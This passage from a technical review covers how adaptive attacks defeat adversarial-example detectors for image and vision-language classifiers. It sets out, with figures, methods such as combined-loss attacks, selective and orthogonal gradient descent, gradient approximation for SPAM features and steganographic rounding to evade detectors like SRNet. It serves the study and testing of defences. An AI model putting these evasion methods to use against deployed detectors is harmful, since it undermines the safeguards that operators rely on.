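D is the detector's raw output, which is positive for images it flags and negative for images it accepts. Suppose the classifier's largest score is 10, for "cat". If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and the combined network outputs "adversarial". If D is −0.2, the extra class scores 8 and the network outputs "cat". This works as long as the largest score is positive. Carlini and Wagner then ran their usual L2 attack on the combined network as if it were a single classifier.

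The form of the extra score matters because their attack uses one constant, c, to weigh progress toward the target against the size of the change. If the measure of progress varies by several orders of magnitude, no value of c works well throughout the search. The combined score is mostly linear in the raw outputs, which vary much less than probabilities do.

The fixed attack in the next table is the same L2 attack, aimed at the classifier alone. The last column gives the average L2 change needed, first without the detector and then with it, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

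| Detector | Images | Flagged under the fixed attack | Evasion by the adaptive attack | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98.5% | 100% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | 100% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% of clean images | complete | 0.169 → 0.227 |

Both MNIST detectors did very well against the fixed attack, but an attacker could evade them with a change only 10% to 13% larger. On CIFAR-10, the same two designs did poorly even against the fixed attack, flagging 40% of clean images when set to catch 70% of adversarial ones. Evading them required a change less than 5% larger.

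The detector of Metzen and colleagues had caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA, but a stronger fixed attack was enough to expose its weakness. The adaptive attack needed a change of 0.227, about a third larger than without the detector. This change is too small to see, since spreading it evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would shift each value by about one step out of 255.

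Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested, those that relied on another neural network were the least effective. This makes sense because such a detector, like the classifier, has gradients that an attack can follow. The attacker can also adjust thousands of pixel values, and the detector adds only one more condition to meet.

### A detector that was harder to fool

One of the ten did better. Feinman and colleagues had proposed measuring the classifier's uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Their detector runs the classifier many times, with different units switched off each time, and computes

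U = sum over all classes of the variance of that class's probability

U is zero if the probabilities are the same in every run. The detector rejects an image when U exceeds a threshold, in the hope that answers vary more between runs for adversarial images than for clean ones. It detected 75% of the fixed attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector by adding an extra class based on U, much as before. It still caught 60% of the images. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported that figure as evidence of robustness.

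The search was difficult because U depends on the classifier's probabilities, which vary too widely for any single c to work. Carlini and Wagner therefore dropped the extra class, drew a number of fixed networks, each with its own random set of units switched off, and averaged the ordinary attack loss over them. If an image gets the target label from every network in a large enough sample, it will very probably get the same label from the next random network, which keeps U low. This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time.

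The attack did need larger changes. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner report is about five times the change needed without the detector. That is still invisible, since spreading it evenly would change each pixel value by about five steps out of 255.

The randomness makes the detector harder to attack. An attacker who knows every parameter still can't know which units the next run will switch off, so the image has to fool networks the attacker hasn't seen. Carlini and Wagner found this about as hard as making an example that transfers between separately trained networks. They considered this detector the only one of the ten they hadn't completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

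### How a weighted sum wastes the budget

Many later evaluations used a more direct objective than the extra class. They minimised

classifier loss + λ × detector score

within a fixed budget, where λ sets the relative importance of fooling the detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* argues that this objective often makes a detector look stronger than it is. The search can keep pushing the detector's score down long after the detector accepts the image, and leave too little of the budget for fooling the classifier. The paper calls this "perturbation waste". It can also happen the other way round.

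For example, suppose the correct class leads by 3, the detector's score is 2, and an attacker who can make 5 units of change has to bring both below zero. Each unit used against the classifier lowers the lead by 1, and each unit used against the detector lowers its score by 2. Using 3.5 units against the classifier and 1.5 against the detector brings the lead to −0.5 and the score to −1, so the attack succeeds.

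Suppose the search now minimises the lead plus λ times the score. With λ = 1, the successful attack has a total of −1.5. Using all 5 units on the detector leaves the lead at 3 and lowers the score to −8, for a total of −5, so the search returns an image that the detector accepts but the classifier labels correctly. With λ = 0.4, the search uses all 5 units on the classifier, and the detector catches the image. The same two failures occur for every λ above and below 0.5 respectively. An evaluator could try a hundred values of λ and report that the defence had held, even though an image that fools both the classifier and the detector exists.

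Real networks aren't linear, so some value of λ often does work. But the right value may differ from one image to the next, and it may also change between the beginning and end of a search.

The remedy is to stop optimising for a goal once the image meets it. Carlini and Wagner had done something like this in 2017 against a detector that measures how typical an image's activations are for its class. Their penalty fell to zero once the image looked more typical than half of the training images. The 2021 paper turns the idea into a general rule, called selective gradient descent:

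1. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, take a step that lowers the classifier loss and ignore the detector.
2. If it does, take a step that lowers the detector's score and ignore the classifier.
3. After each step, bring the image back within the budget, and repeat.

This can still go wrong if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step then undoes the one before. A second version, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the conflicting part of the step:

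step = a − (a·b / b·b) b

Here a is the gradient for the current goal and b is the gradient for the other. With two pixels, if a is (3, 4) and b is (1, 0), the step becomes (0, 4). If the step is small enough, it makes progress on the current goal without affecting progress on the other.

The paper attacks four published detectors. One uses SPAM features and is slow to run, so the paper tries only the orthogonal version on it. The other three screen CIFAR-10 images, and the paper tries both versions on each. Dense Layer Analysis is the alarm model of Sperl and colleagues, and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector of Tian and colleagues compares two classifiers. In the third, the honeypot defence, the defender trains the classifier so that certain small patterns easily trigger a wrong label. Gradient attacks tend to drift toward these built-in weaknesses, producing activations that match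 a signature the detector checks for.

The next table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded at an L-infinity budget of 0.01 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The detection threshold flagged 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
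| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |

At the more usual budget of 8/255, both versions succeeded at least 99.6% of the time against all three. Even if the defenders had rejected half of all clean images, the better version would have succeeded at least 86% of the time at that budget.

In the first row, the simpler version of the attack got past Dense Layer Analysis more than twice as often as the orthogonal version at the smaller budget. The orthogonal version is more refined, but testing with it alone would have made the detector seem to stop most attacks at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues had warned a year earlier that no single attack works against every defence and that evaluators can't automate their tests.

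The honeypot detector relies on attacks behaving in a predictable way. Its AUC was 0.994 against FGSM, which follows the easiest direction and so ends up in the trap. An attack that takes account of the detector can avoid the trap. The original defenders supplied their trained models, and the honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis teams confirmed that the new images evaded their detectors.

### Training the detector on attacks aimed at it

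If a detector fails because it wasn't trained on adaptive attacks, the natural fix is to train it on some. Metzen and colleagues proposed this in 2017, alongside their ordinary detector. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector without adaptive attacks, so we can't tell from their result how well the version trained on them would have done.

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, took the idea further and trained one detector for each class. The detector for "cat" learns to tell clean pictures of cats from pictures of other things that an attack has made as cat-like as the budget allows. Its training minimises

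(average worst-case loss on images of other classes) + (average loss on clean images of its own class)

PGD approximates the worst case over every change within the budget. The training is asymmetrical because it attacks only the images from other classes. When the classifier labels a new image "cat", the cat detector accepts or rejects that label. In a second version, the detectors also classify the image, assigning it to the class whose detector gives the highest score.

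On CIFAR-10 they trained with a budget of 8 (L-infinity, pixels from 0 to 255) and 40 attack steps. When they increased the attack to 500 steps, the AUCs of the first two detectors barely changed, ending at 0.92 and 0.95. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 and 0.5 (pixels from 0 to 1), the first two detectors' AUCs stayed above 0.997 after 2,000 steps.

They also asked how large a change an attacker needs to evade the second version on every image, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the average L2 change was 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the dropout detector. The larger changes could mean that the second version is harder to evade, or that the attack missed smaller changes that would have worked.

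Yin and colleagues tried Carlini and Wagner's extra class, but the search tended to get stuck, with the classifier's label flipping back and forth while the detectors still rejected the image. They replaced it with a rule that first fools the classifier and then works on the detectors. This is essentially selective gradient descent, which appeared two years later.

But this rule can miss attacks that would work when the detectors are used alongside a separate classifier. In the second stage, the attack raises the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. Suppose the picture shows a dog and the classifier now labels it "cat". If the deer detector has the highest score, the attack raises that score, while the system checks the cat detector and rejects the image. The evaluation counts this as a failed attack, even if a search that aimed for "cat" or "deer" throughout would have succeeded.

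Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this defence along with twelve others. They list it among the cases that need a consistent loss function, meaning one whose best value guarantees a successful attack. The weighted sum in the example above isn't consistent either. They also use this defence to illustrate a general problem with adversarial training. If the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial images that exist, the detector never learns to reject them.

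### Moving adversarial images into a cluster of their own

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) starts from a plot of a network's last layer, in which clean images of each digit form a cluster. Adversarial images also form clusters, which overlap the clean clusters of the digits they imitate. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest clean cluster can therefore do little to tell the adversarial images from clean ones.

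They therefore trained a network to separate the clusters. In each round, they attacked the current network, assigned the successful attacks to an extra cluster with its own centre, and kept the original labels of the failed ones. They then adjusted the network to bring every image closer to its assigned centre. The finished network labels an image by the nearest class centre and rejects it if that centre is too far away. It replaces the original classifier, since it both classifies images and detects attacks.

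The design also makes the adaptive test easier to trust. An attacker only has to bring the image close enough to the centre of a wrong class, so one distance measures progress towards both fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and there is no λ to tune. Joe and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps, tried several step sizes and kept the result that was worst for the defence. Their thresholds flagged 1% of clean images.

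The table gives the success rate of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. For comparison, the table includes two adversarially trained classifiers that reject images they classify with low confidence. One is from Mądry and colleagues, and the other uses a related method called TRADES.

| Budget | Separated clusters | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
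|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | 61% | 80% | 82% |
| L2, 1.0 | 48% | 67% | 74% |
| L1, 50 | 72% | 98% | 99% |

The first row gives results for the budget that Joe and colleagues trained for, where the separated clusters do no better than a robust classifier with a confidence threshold. They do better when the attacker uses a larger budget or a different distance measure. That is useful because real attackers may not stay within the training budget, but an attack success rate of 72% is still too high for a working defence.

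On MNIST, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time at the training budget of 0.3 and up to 51% at 0.4. When Joe and colleagues left out the extra cluster and gave every attacked image its original label, the success rate at 0.4 rose to 85%, so the extra cluster contributed to the defense.

### The signature-guided verifier

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, returned to the original plan of leaving the classifier frozen. They train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. Each adversarial training image comes from an attack with three goals:

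1. Make the classifier output a chosen wrong label.
2. Lower the verifier's probability for the correct label.
3. Make the classifier's activations resemble the "signature" of the wrong class, a set of up to 256 activations that distinguish clean members of that class from impostors.

The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. After training, the defender discards the signatures, and the detector's score is

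A = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

If the classifier labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier used to check the first classifier's label.

The training attacks took seven steps within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (pixel values from 0 to 1). The tests used either 80 steps of PGD with the same limit or 160 steps of an attack with an L2 limit of 3.0. Both test attacks took account of the detector. The share of attacks accepted was measured at thresholds that flagged 5.1% to 5.6% of clean images.

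| Images | PGD attacks accepted | PGD attacks flagged at 1% false positives | L2 attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 22% | 96% |
| SVHN | 57% | 25% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 29% | 38% |

Four simpler detectors, based on the classifier's confidence or activations, accepted between 97% and 100% of the PGD attacks aimed at them. The verifier did clearly better, but it still accepted more than half of the attacks.

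Nearly all of the improvement comes from the adaptive training images. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left them out on CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 99.8% of the attacks. The signatures that give the method its name made the verifier more accurate on clean images but slightly worse at detecting attacks. It accepted 57% of the CIFAR-10 attacks with the signatures and 51% without them.

The size of the changes may help explain the last column. An L2 change of 3.0, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image of 32 by 32 pixels, is about 14 steps out of 255 per value, well beyond the budget of 8 used in training. STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the same L2 change is less than five steps per value. If the tests kept the original size, the attacker had a smaller budget relative to the image.

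The 57% figure is probably low, for two reasons. All the attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any wrong label. The search was also fairly short, at 80 steps compared with Joe and colleagues' 1,000. Two other L-infinity attacks had almost the same success rates, but one of them finishes with 80 steps of the same detector-aware PGD, so it isn't much of an independent check.

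### GeoDetect

Not all recent detectors train on adaptive attacks. One that doesn't is *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), which is for vision-language models. It compares the model's internal representation of an image with those of clean reference images. One version measures the distance to the nearest references. Another measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

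The standard attacks used a budget of 8/255 (L-infinity, pixels from 0 to 1) and ten steps. On two collections of captioned photographs, the distance version had an AUC of at least 99.5% for fixed attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adaptive attacks lowered this to between 60% and 74%. Adaptive attacks on two other models, ALBEF and TCL, lowered the AUC to about 50% on one of the collections, no better than guessing. The LID version's AUC ranged from 32% to 95%, depending on the model, photographs and attack.

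Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust to adaptive attacks, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 50%. They also tried selective gradient descent and drew the same conclusion.

Some of the higher figures may be due to weak attacks. For one type of attack on ALBEF, the LID version's AUC was 74% when the attacker ignored the detector and 90% when the attacker tried to evade it. Knowing about the detector can't leave an attacker worse off, because the attacker could always use the attack that ignores it. The two tests used different batch sizes, which may account for part of the difference, but a result like this usually means the attacker's search went wrong.

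The figures for GeoDetect, the verifier and the separated clusters all come from the defenders' own attacks. Yin and colleagues' detectors also did well in their designers' tests, but they held up less well when someone else attacked them.

### What evaluators now report

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study by asking anyone proposing a detector to test it with strong iterative attacks instead of FGSM or JSMA alone, show that white-box attacks fail, and report results on more than MNIST. They also asked for source code, because seven of the ten detectors they studied had been released without it and they had to rebuild them. The request for code has had the clearest effect. By 2020, all thirteen groups whose defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked had published their code or supplied it on request.

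Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent and adding complications only when it fails. Their own attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenders had tried. If a defence has many parts, it is often enough to attack the one or two that matter. Against many detectors, they suggest choosing a clean image from another class and changing the input until its activations at an inner layer match that image's. A detector that uses those activations then has little to distinguish the input from a clean image.

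An evaluator can also check for signs that an attack's search is weak without knowing a better one. Joe and colleagues added attack steps, up to 2,000 on MNIST, until the success rate stopped rising. They also checked that attackers with less knowledge did no better than the white-box attacker, since doing better would suggest that the detector was merely hiding its gradients.

Researchers still disagree about which numbers to report. Yin and colleagues preferred the AUC because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Joe and colleagues, like the designers of the verifier, followed Carlini and Wagner in reporting results at a 1% false positive rate. The tests of orthogonal gradient descent used false positive rates of 5% and 50%.

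The choice between AUC and results at a fixed false positive rate can change how well a detector appears to work. Against the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the verifier has an AUC of 65%, but at 1% false positives it catches only 1.4% of the attacks, while flagging images at random would catch 1%. In Joe and colleagues' tests at an L-infinity budget of 0.06, the classifier of Mądry and colleagues looked like the better detector by AUC, with 0.64 compared with 0.42 for the separated clusters. But with thresholds set to flag 1% of clean images, attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the classifier and 61% against the separated clusters. Part of this difference comes from how well each system labels the images it accepts, which matters to an attacker but is not measured by the AUC.

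## Tests by attackers who know the detector: pixel statistics

When Liu and colleagues proposed their detectors, Carlini and Wagner had already fooled several neural-network detectors by attacking the detector and the classifier together. Liu and colleagues argued that nobody could do this directly to their detectors, because they contain no neural network. The detectors compute SPAM or SRM features by fixed rules and pass them to an ensemble of Fisher discriminants. Liu and colleagues didn't test the claim with an attack, and their paper ends by calling such an attack an open problem.

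### What a missing gradient prevents

The adaptive attacks on trained detectors follow gradients, but a feature that counts rounded pixel differences has no useful gradient. If two neighbouring pixels differ by 2 and an attack raises the difference to 2.1, it still rounds to 2, so no count changes and the gradient is zero. If the attack raises it to 2.6, it rounds to 3 and the counts jump. The gradient therefore doesn't show which way to change the pixels, and a change affects the counts only once it is large enough to alter a rounded difference.

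The discriminants are a smaller obstacle. Each one computes a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is simple. Only the final vote is discontinuous, and an attacker who knows the weights can try to lower the average of the sums instead.

This only blocks one way of searching for an image that fools both systems. It doesn't affect whether such an image exists, and an attacker can get around the problem in at least two ways.

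The slow way is to change a pixel by a whole step and run the detector again. Chen, Tondi and others (not the group behind PACA) published such an attack in 2017, before Liu and colleagues called the problem open. According to *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier* (Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, 2023), the attack raises one pixel by 1, records how the detector's score changes, and repeats this for every pixel. It then changes the pixels that have the largest effect, and starts again if the detector still rejects the image. The target was a support vector machine that used SPAM features to spot edited photographs rather than adversarial ones.

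The fast way is to approximate the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, score the image with the real system. They compute the gradient with a similar smooth function in place of the step that has none. For instance, a difference of 2.4 could count as 0.6 of a 2 and 0.4 of a 3. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. When they also used the smooth function for scoring, the attack worked much worse or failed.

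They tried this and related methods on nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which had been presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of the nine depended on missing or misleading gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of on/off bits that show which levels the value exceeds. This blocks gradients for the same reason that counting does. When thermometer encoding was used without adversarial training, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (pixels from 0 to 1).

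Some later detectors that use pixel statistics don't have this obstacle. Gao and colleagues feed the output of SRM's filters directly into a neural network. The filters are weighted sums, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels.

### An attack on SPAM features

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* addressed the open problem in 2021 with a smooth count. SPAM measures how often a difference of x follows a difference of y. The attack adds up all the differences between x and x + 1 that follow a y, then divides the sum by x. Three differences of exactly 2 give 6/2 = 3, the correct count. If one of them rises to 2.1, the result becomes 3.05, which gives the search a gradient to follow.

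This gradient is crude because it implies that raising a difference always adds to the count of 2s, although a difference that reaches 3 no longer counts as a 2. The published formula also divides by zero when the difference x is 0, which is very common in smooth areas, so the code must handle those entries separately. But the gradient only has to guide the attack's search against the original detector, which still makes ordinary counts.

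The test used ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the target label and passed the detector. Budgets are L-infinity distances on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Budget | Success when 5% of clean images are flagged | Success when 50% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 54% |
| 0.031 | 100% | 62% |

The 54% is about what guessing would give. If adversarial images score just like clean ones, a threshold that flags half of the clean images also flags half of the adversarial ones, and a threshold that flags 5% of the clean images misses 95% of the adversarial ones. The AUC of almost exactly 0.5 fits this. The attack could not easily push an image's score below that of the clean original, but against the three CIFAR-10 detectors in the same paper, it could often make adversarial images look less suspicious than a typical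 clean one.

The paper contrasts its 98.8% with a success rate of about 3% in the original evaluation. That baseline makes SPAM look better than it was, because it matches the miss rate for FGSM at a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the easiest attack for SPAM to catch. Carlini and Wagner's attack got past plain SPAM 32% of the time, even though the detector was flagging 30% of clean images. These were all fixed attacks that didn't account for the detector, so the jump from 3% to 98.8% mostly shows how much doing so helps an attacker.

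### How far the attack tested the original detector

The attack targeted a simplified version of Liu and colleagues' detector, with a small three-layer neural network in place of their ensemble of discriminants. The attack paper's reason for the change was that the claim worth testing was about the SPAM features, not the classifier. The substitution probably matters little, since the discriminants' weighted sums are easy to differentiate, but nobody ran the attack on the ensemble.

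The features may also have been simpler. The paper's formulas describe pairs of successive differences, which would give 2 × 7² = 98 features, whereas Liu and colleagues used runs of three, which give 2 × 7³ = 686.

Attacking SRM was left to others, on the grounds that it follows the same principle as SPAM and has only a marginal benefit. The benefit was marginal for FGSM at a budget of 8, where both detectors caught nearly every image, but it was larger for Carlini and Wagner's attack, where SRM missed only 9% of the images and raised far fewer false alarms than SPAM. An attacker could probably smooth SRM's counts in the same way. But SRM counts patterns of four residuals from 45 predictors, so the attacker would have to keep many more statistics close to normal, and this test doesn't show how large a change that would take.

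The paper doesn't mention weighting pixels by their probability of change, which gave Liu and colleagues their best results. The weights come from the classifier's response to the incoming image, so an attack that changes the image also changes the weights. An attacker could account for this by differentiating the classifier's gradient. Treating the weights as fixed would be simpler and might work well enough, since an image and its adversarial copy have quite similar weights.

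Despite these limits, the experiment shows that SPAM's lack of a gradient did not protect it, and that SPAM features alone do not reliably separate adversarial images from clean ones when an attacker targets those features. The enhanced SRM detector may be just as weak, but the experiment can't establish that.

### Hand-designed features still cost the attacker something

Lorch and colleagues attacked a SPAM-based detector whose classifier really wasn't a neural network. It was a support vector machine that told original photographs from rescaled ones, using 50 features. (They called theirs the first white-box attack on such a detector, evidently unaware of the 2021 one.) Their attack worked as follows:

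1. Compute the exact SPAM features and the detector's score.
2. Compute the gradient as if each group of residuals belonged partly to several patterns, with the largest share going to the closest pattern.
3. Change the image along that gradient and round every pixel to a whole number.
4. If the detector now accepts the image, tighten the limit on the size of the change. If it doesn't, loosen the limit.

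If the shares in step 2 favour the closest pattern too strongly, the gradient nearly vanishes again, but if the shares are too even, the gradient no longer reflects the real features.

The attack succeeded on all 100 test images, which were greyscale and 512 by 512 pixels. The root-mean-square change was 0.193 on a scale of 0 to 255, about the same as changing one pixel in 27 by a single step. The slow attack from 2017 also succeeded on every image, with a change of 0.207. The missing gradient therefore hardly protected the detector, even from an attacker who didn't try to approximate it smoothly.

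But when Lorch and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network for the same task, fooling it took a change of only 0.041, or about one pixel in 600. By this measure the SPAM-based detector was nearly five times as hard to fool, though both changes are far too small to see. The attacker also had an easier job than someone attacking an image classifier, because there was no second system to fool.

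They also tried to make attacks harder by combining three support vector machines and accepting an image only if all three did. At the ordinary threshold, this raised the change the attacker needed to make from 0.193 to 0.264. With stricter thresholds that rejected 1% or 25% of genuine photographs, the combination was no harder to fool than a single machine, but it was clearly harder to fool at thresholds that rejected half or more.

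### Why the pixels must be whole numbers

Most attacks change pixel values by fractional amounts, which an ordinary image file can't store. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) explains that an input that fools the network may no longer do so after it is converted back into a valid image.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, describe adversarial changes as fragile signals that rounding can destroy. This is plausible given the size of the changes. The PGD images in their steganalysis trial had an average L2 change of 84 (pixels from 0 to 255). Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, that would be about 0.22 per value, and rounding to the nearest whole number would restore the original picture exactly.

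An attack that leaves fractional pixel values is weaker evidence against a detector, because ordinary image files don't store them. The description of the 2021 attack on SPAM includes no rounding step. Rounding is unlikely to stop that attack, since Lorch and colleagues rounded after every step and still succeeded, but it could change the 98.8% figure somewhat.

Rounding also lets the attacker choose whether each fractional value goes up or down, so an image with 150,528 such values has 2^150,528 possible roundings. Only some of them keep the wrong label, and some are harder than others for a detector to distinguish from natural images.

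### Steganographic costs

People who hide messages in images have to make a similar choice. They score every possible change to every pixel by how much they estimate it would help a detector, then look for the set of changes that carries the message with the lowest total score. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet and colleagues tried three versions of such scores for deciding how to round an adversarial image.

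HILL sets a penalty for changing each pixel. It filters the image to measure fine detail, averages the result over nearby pixels, takes the reciprocal and smooths the resulting penalties. The penalty is therefore low in detailed areas and high in smooth ones. The filter is the 3 by 3 grid that Schöttle and colleagues used to compute residuals in their detector, multiplied by −4. The attacker uses it to find places where such a detector already predicts pixels poorly.

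MiPod estimates the variance σ² of the noise at each pixel, and sets the cost of changing that pixel by ℓ to

ℓ² / σ²

If an attacker changes a pixel by 1 in a patch of sky with σ² = 1, the penalty is 1, the same as for a change of 10 in foliage with σ² = 100.

GINA starts from costs like these but adjusts them for changes already made nearby. It divides the image into 12 interleaved sets of values, four for each colour, and handles one set at a time. If the changes already made around a pixel are upward on average, GINA divides the cost of another upward change by nine. Neighbouring values then tend to change in the same direction. This raises ρ in the earlier formula for the variance that an attack adds to the difference between two neighbours, 2s²(1 − ρ), and so reduces the trace.

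The cheapest option of all is to leave the picture alone, which would undo the attack. The method therefore minimises

total cost + λ × (log-probability of the correct label − log-probability of the wrong label)

The part in brackets is negative as long as the classifier scores the wrong label above the correct one. Raising λ makes the wrong label more secure but the changes to the image more conspicuous, and lowering it has the opposite effects. The attack searches for the smallest λ at which the real classifier still gets the image wrong.

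With MiPod's costs, the best change to a pixel, before rounding, is λgσ²/2, where g measures how much raising that pixel helps the wrong label. If λg is 0.1, a sky pixel with σ² = 1 changes by 0.05, which rounds to zero, while a foliage pixel with σ² = 40 changes by 2.

A parameter called d limits how far rounding can move a pixel's change from its value in the original attack. If the original attack adds 0.3 to a pixel, d = 2 allows a rounded change of 0 or 1, and d = 4 allows −1, 0, 1 or 2.

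### What the costs did to detection

Bonnet and colleagues used 18,000 ImageNet images, 1,000 of them for testing. Their strongest detector was SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis. Like PACA's image network, it avoids pooling, which would blur faint signals. They trained it on the same clean images and FGSM copies as SRM, again with 5% false positives.

Against fixed attacks, SRNet caught between 93% and 95% of the images from FGSM, PGD, DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack, while SRM caught 65% to 80%. An attacker using PGD had a 5.9% chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet.

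The next table shows the results of rounding the PGD images in different ways. The attack fooled the classifier, EfficientNet-b0, about 88% of the time in every row. The last two columns give the share of adversarial images flagged by a colour version of SRM and by SRNet.

| Rounding | Average L2 change (pixels 0 to 255) | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a small L2 change | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
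| HILL, d = 4 | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| MiPod, d = 4 | 114 | 72% | 82.6% |
| GINA, d = 2 | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% |
| GINA, d = 4 | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

HILL and MiPod move the changes into textured areas, and this alone helps the attacker only a little. The big drop comes with GINA, which also makes neighbouring changes agree. At d = 4, the attacker's chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet rises to 69.9%. (The paper's text gives this figure for d = 2, but the table implies about 49% for that setting.)

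The detection rates fall as the changes get larger, so L2 distance is a poor guide to whether a detector will flag an image. SRNet detected 94.8% of the DDN images, which had an average L2 distance of 186, but only 20.7% of the GINA images with an average of 232. Bonnet and colleagues report that even the largest changes that evaded SRNet were invisible to people.

Colour SRM flagged at most 5.4% of the GINA images, which is no better than its 5% rate on clean images. This partly fills the gap left by the attack on SPAM, because it shows that an attacker can reduce a detector based on rich SRM-type features to chance, at least when the detector was trained only on FGSM images.

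They repeated the test on a version of EfficientNet trained with adversarial images. SRNet then caught 87.5% of the attacks with ordinary rounding and 14.2% with GINA at d = 4. Both rates were lower than before, although the attacks changed the images more. Schöttle and colleagues had also found that attacks on a robust network were harder to detect on MNIST. However, the robust EfficientNet resisted more of the attacks, so the chance of fooling both the classifier and the detector was about 62%, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary version.

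The attacker in these trials knew everything about the classifier but never used the detector. The costs depend only on the image, and the search for λ runs only the classifier. SRNet is a neural network with ordinary gradients, so a white-box attacker could also attack it directly and would probably do even better.

### When the defender retrains

Bonnet and colleagues concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender. Their figures support this for a defender who trains the detector once and never retrains it. But SRNet had not been trained on images rounded with GINA. It may have failed because GINA leaves very little trace, or because GINA leaves an unfamiliar one that SRNet could learn to detect. The changes are two to three times as large as with ordinary rounding, so there could well be something to learn. Bonnet and colleagues left retraining to future work. The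 abstract of a companion paper, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, more cautiously describes the changes as "less statistically detectable".

Research on hiding messages in images gives some idea of what retraining can do. The sender can alter an image to fool a steganalyser, a neural network that detects hidden messages, much as an adversarial attack fools a classifier. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, found that such images fooled only a steganalyser trained without them. A steganalyser trained on them detected them easily, because the extra changes had made the images more distinctive. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018) also reports that a retrained steganalyser detected such images better than the one the sender had targeted.

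The sender can respond by limiting how strongly the attack pushes the steganalyser's output. When Ma and colleagues did this, their method did better than ordinary message hiding. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that attackers did well with a moderate confidence setting.

*Natias* (2024) describes a longer contest, in which the defender trains a new steganalyser on the least detectable images so far and the sender then attacks the new steganalyser. A sender who considers only the newest steganalyser might produce images that an older one would catch. *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography* (2019) avoids this with a min-max rule, in which the sender judges each version of an image by the steganalyser that detects it best. If one version scores 0.2 on the first steganalyser and 0.9 on the second, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6, the sender picks the second version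 because its highest score is 0.6 rather than 0.9. *Backpack*, by Bernard, Bas and colleagues, presents this kind of protocol as a general way to improve a hiding method against a wide class of detectors.

In the 2019 trial, the contest raised the error rate of a neural steganalyser from 7% to 20%, and of a steganalyser with hand-designed features from 10% to 23%. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the retrained detectors kept much of their ability, unlike SRNet against GINA.

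The comparison with adversarial images is loose. An attacker doesn't have to fit a message into the picture as a sender does, and so is freer to choose inconspicuous changes, but the image must still be misclassified. Even if retraining helped just as much with adversarial images, an error rate of 20% would be far too high for a service where attacks are rare.

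## Tests by attackers with partial knowledge or only query access

Few real attackers will know a detector's parameters, because the operator can keep them private and need not disclose that a detector exists. This is the best practical argument for using a detector that fails white-box tests. The strength of the argument depends on how much harder an attack is without this knowledge.

### Attacking a substitute

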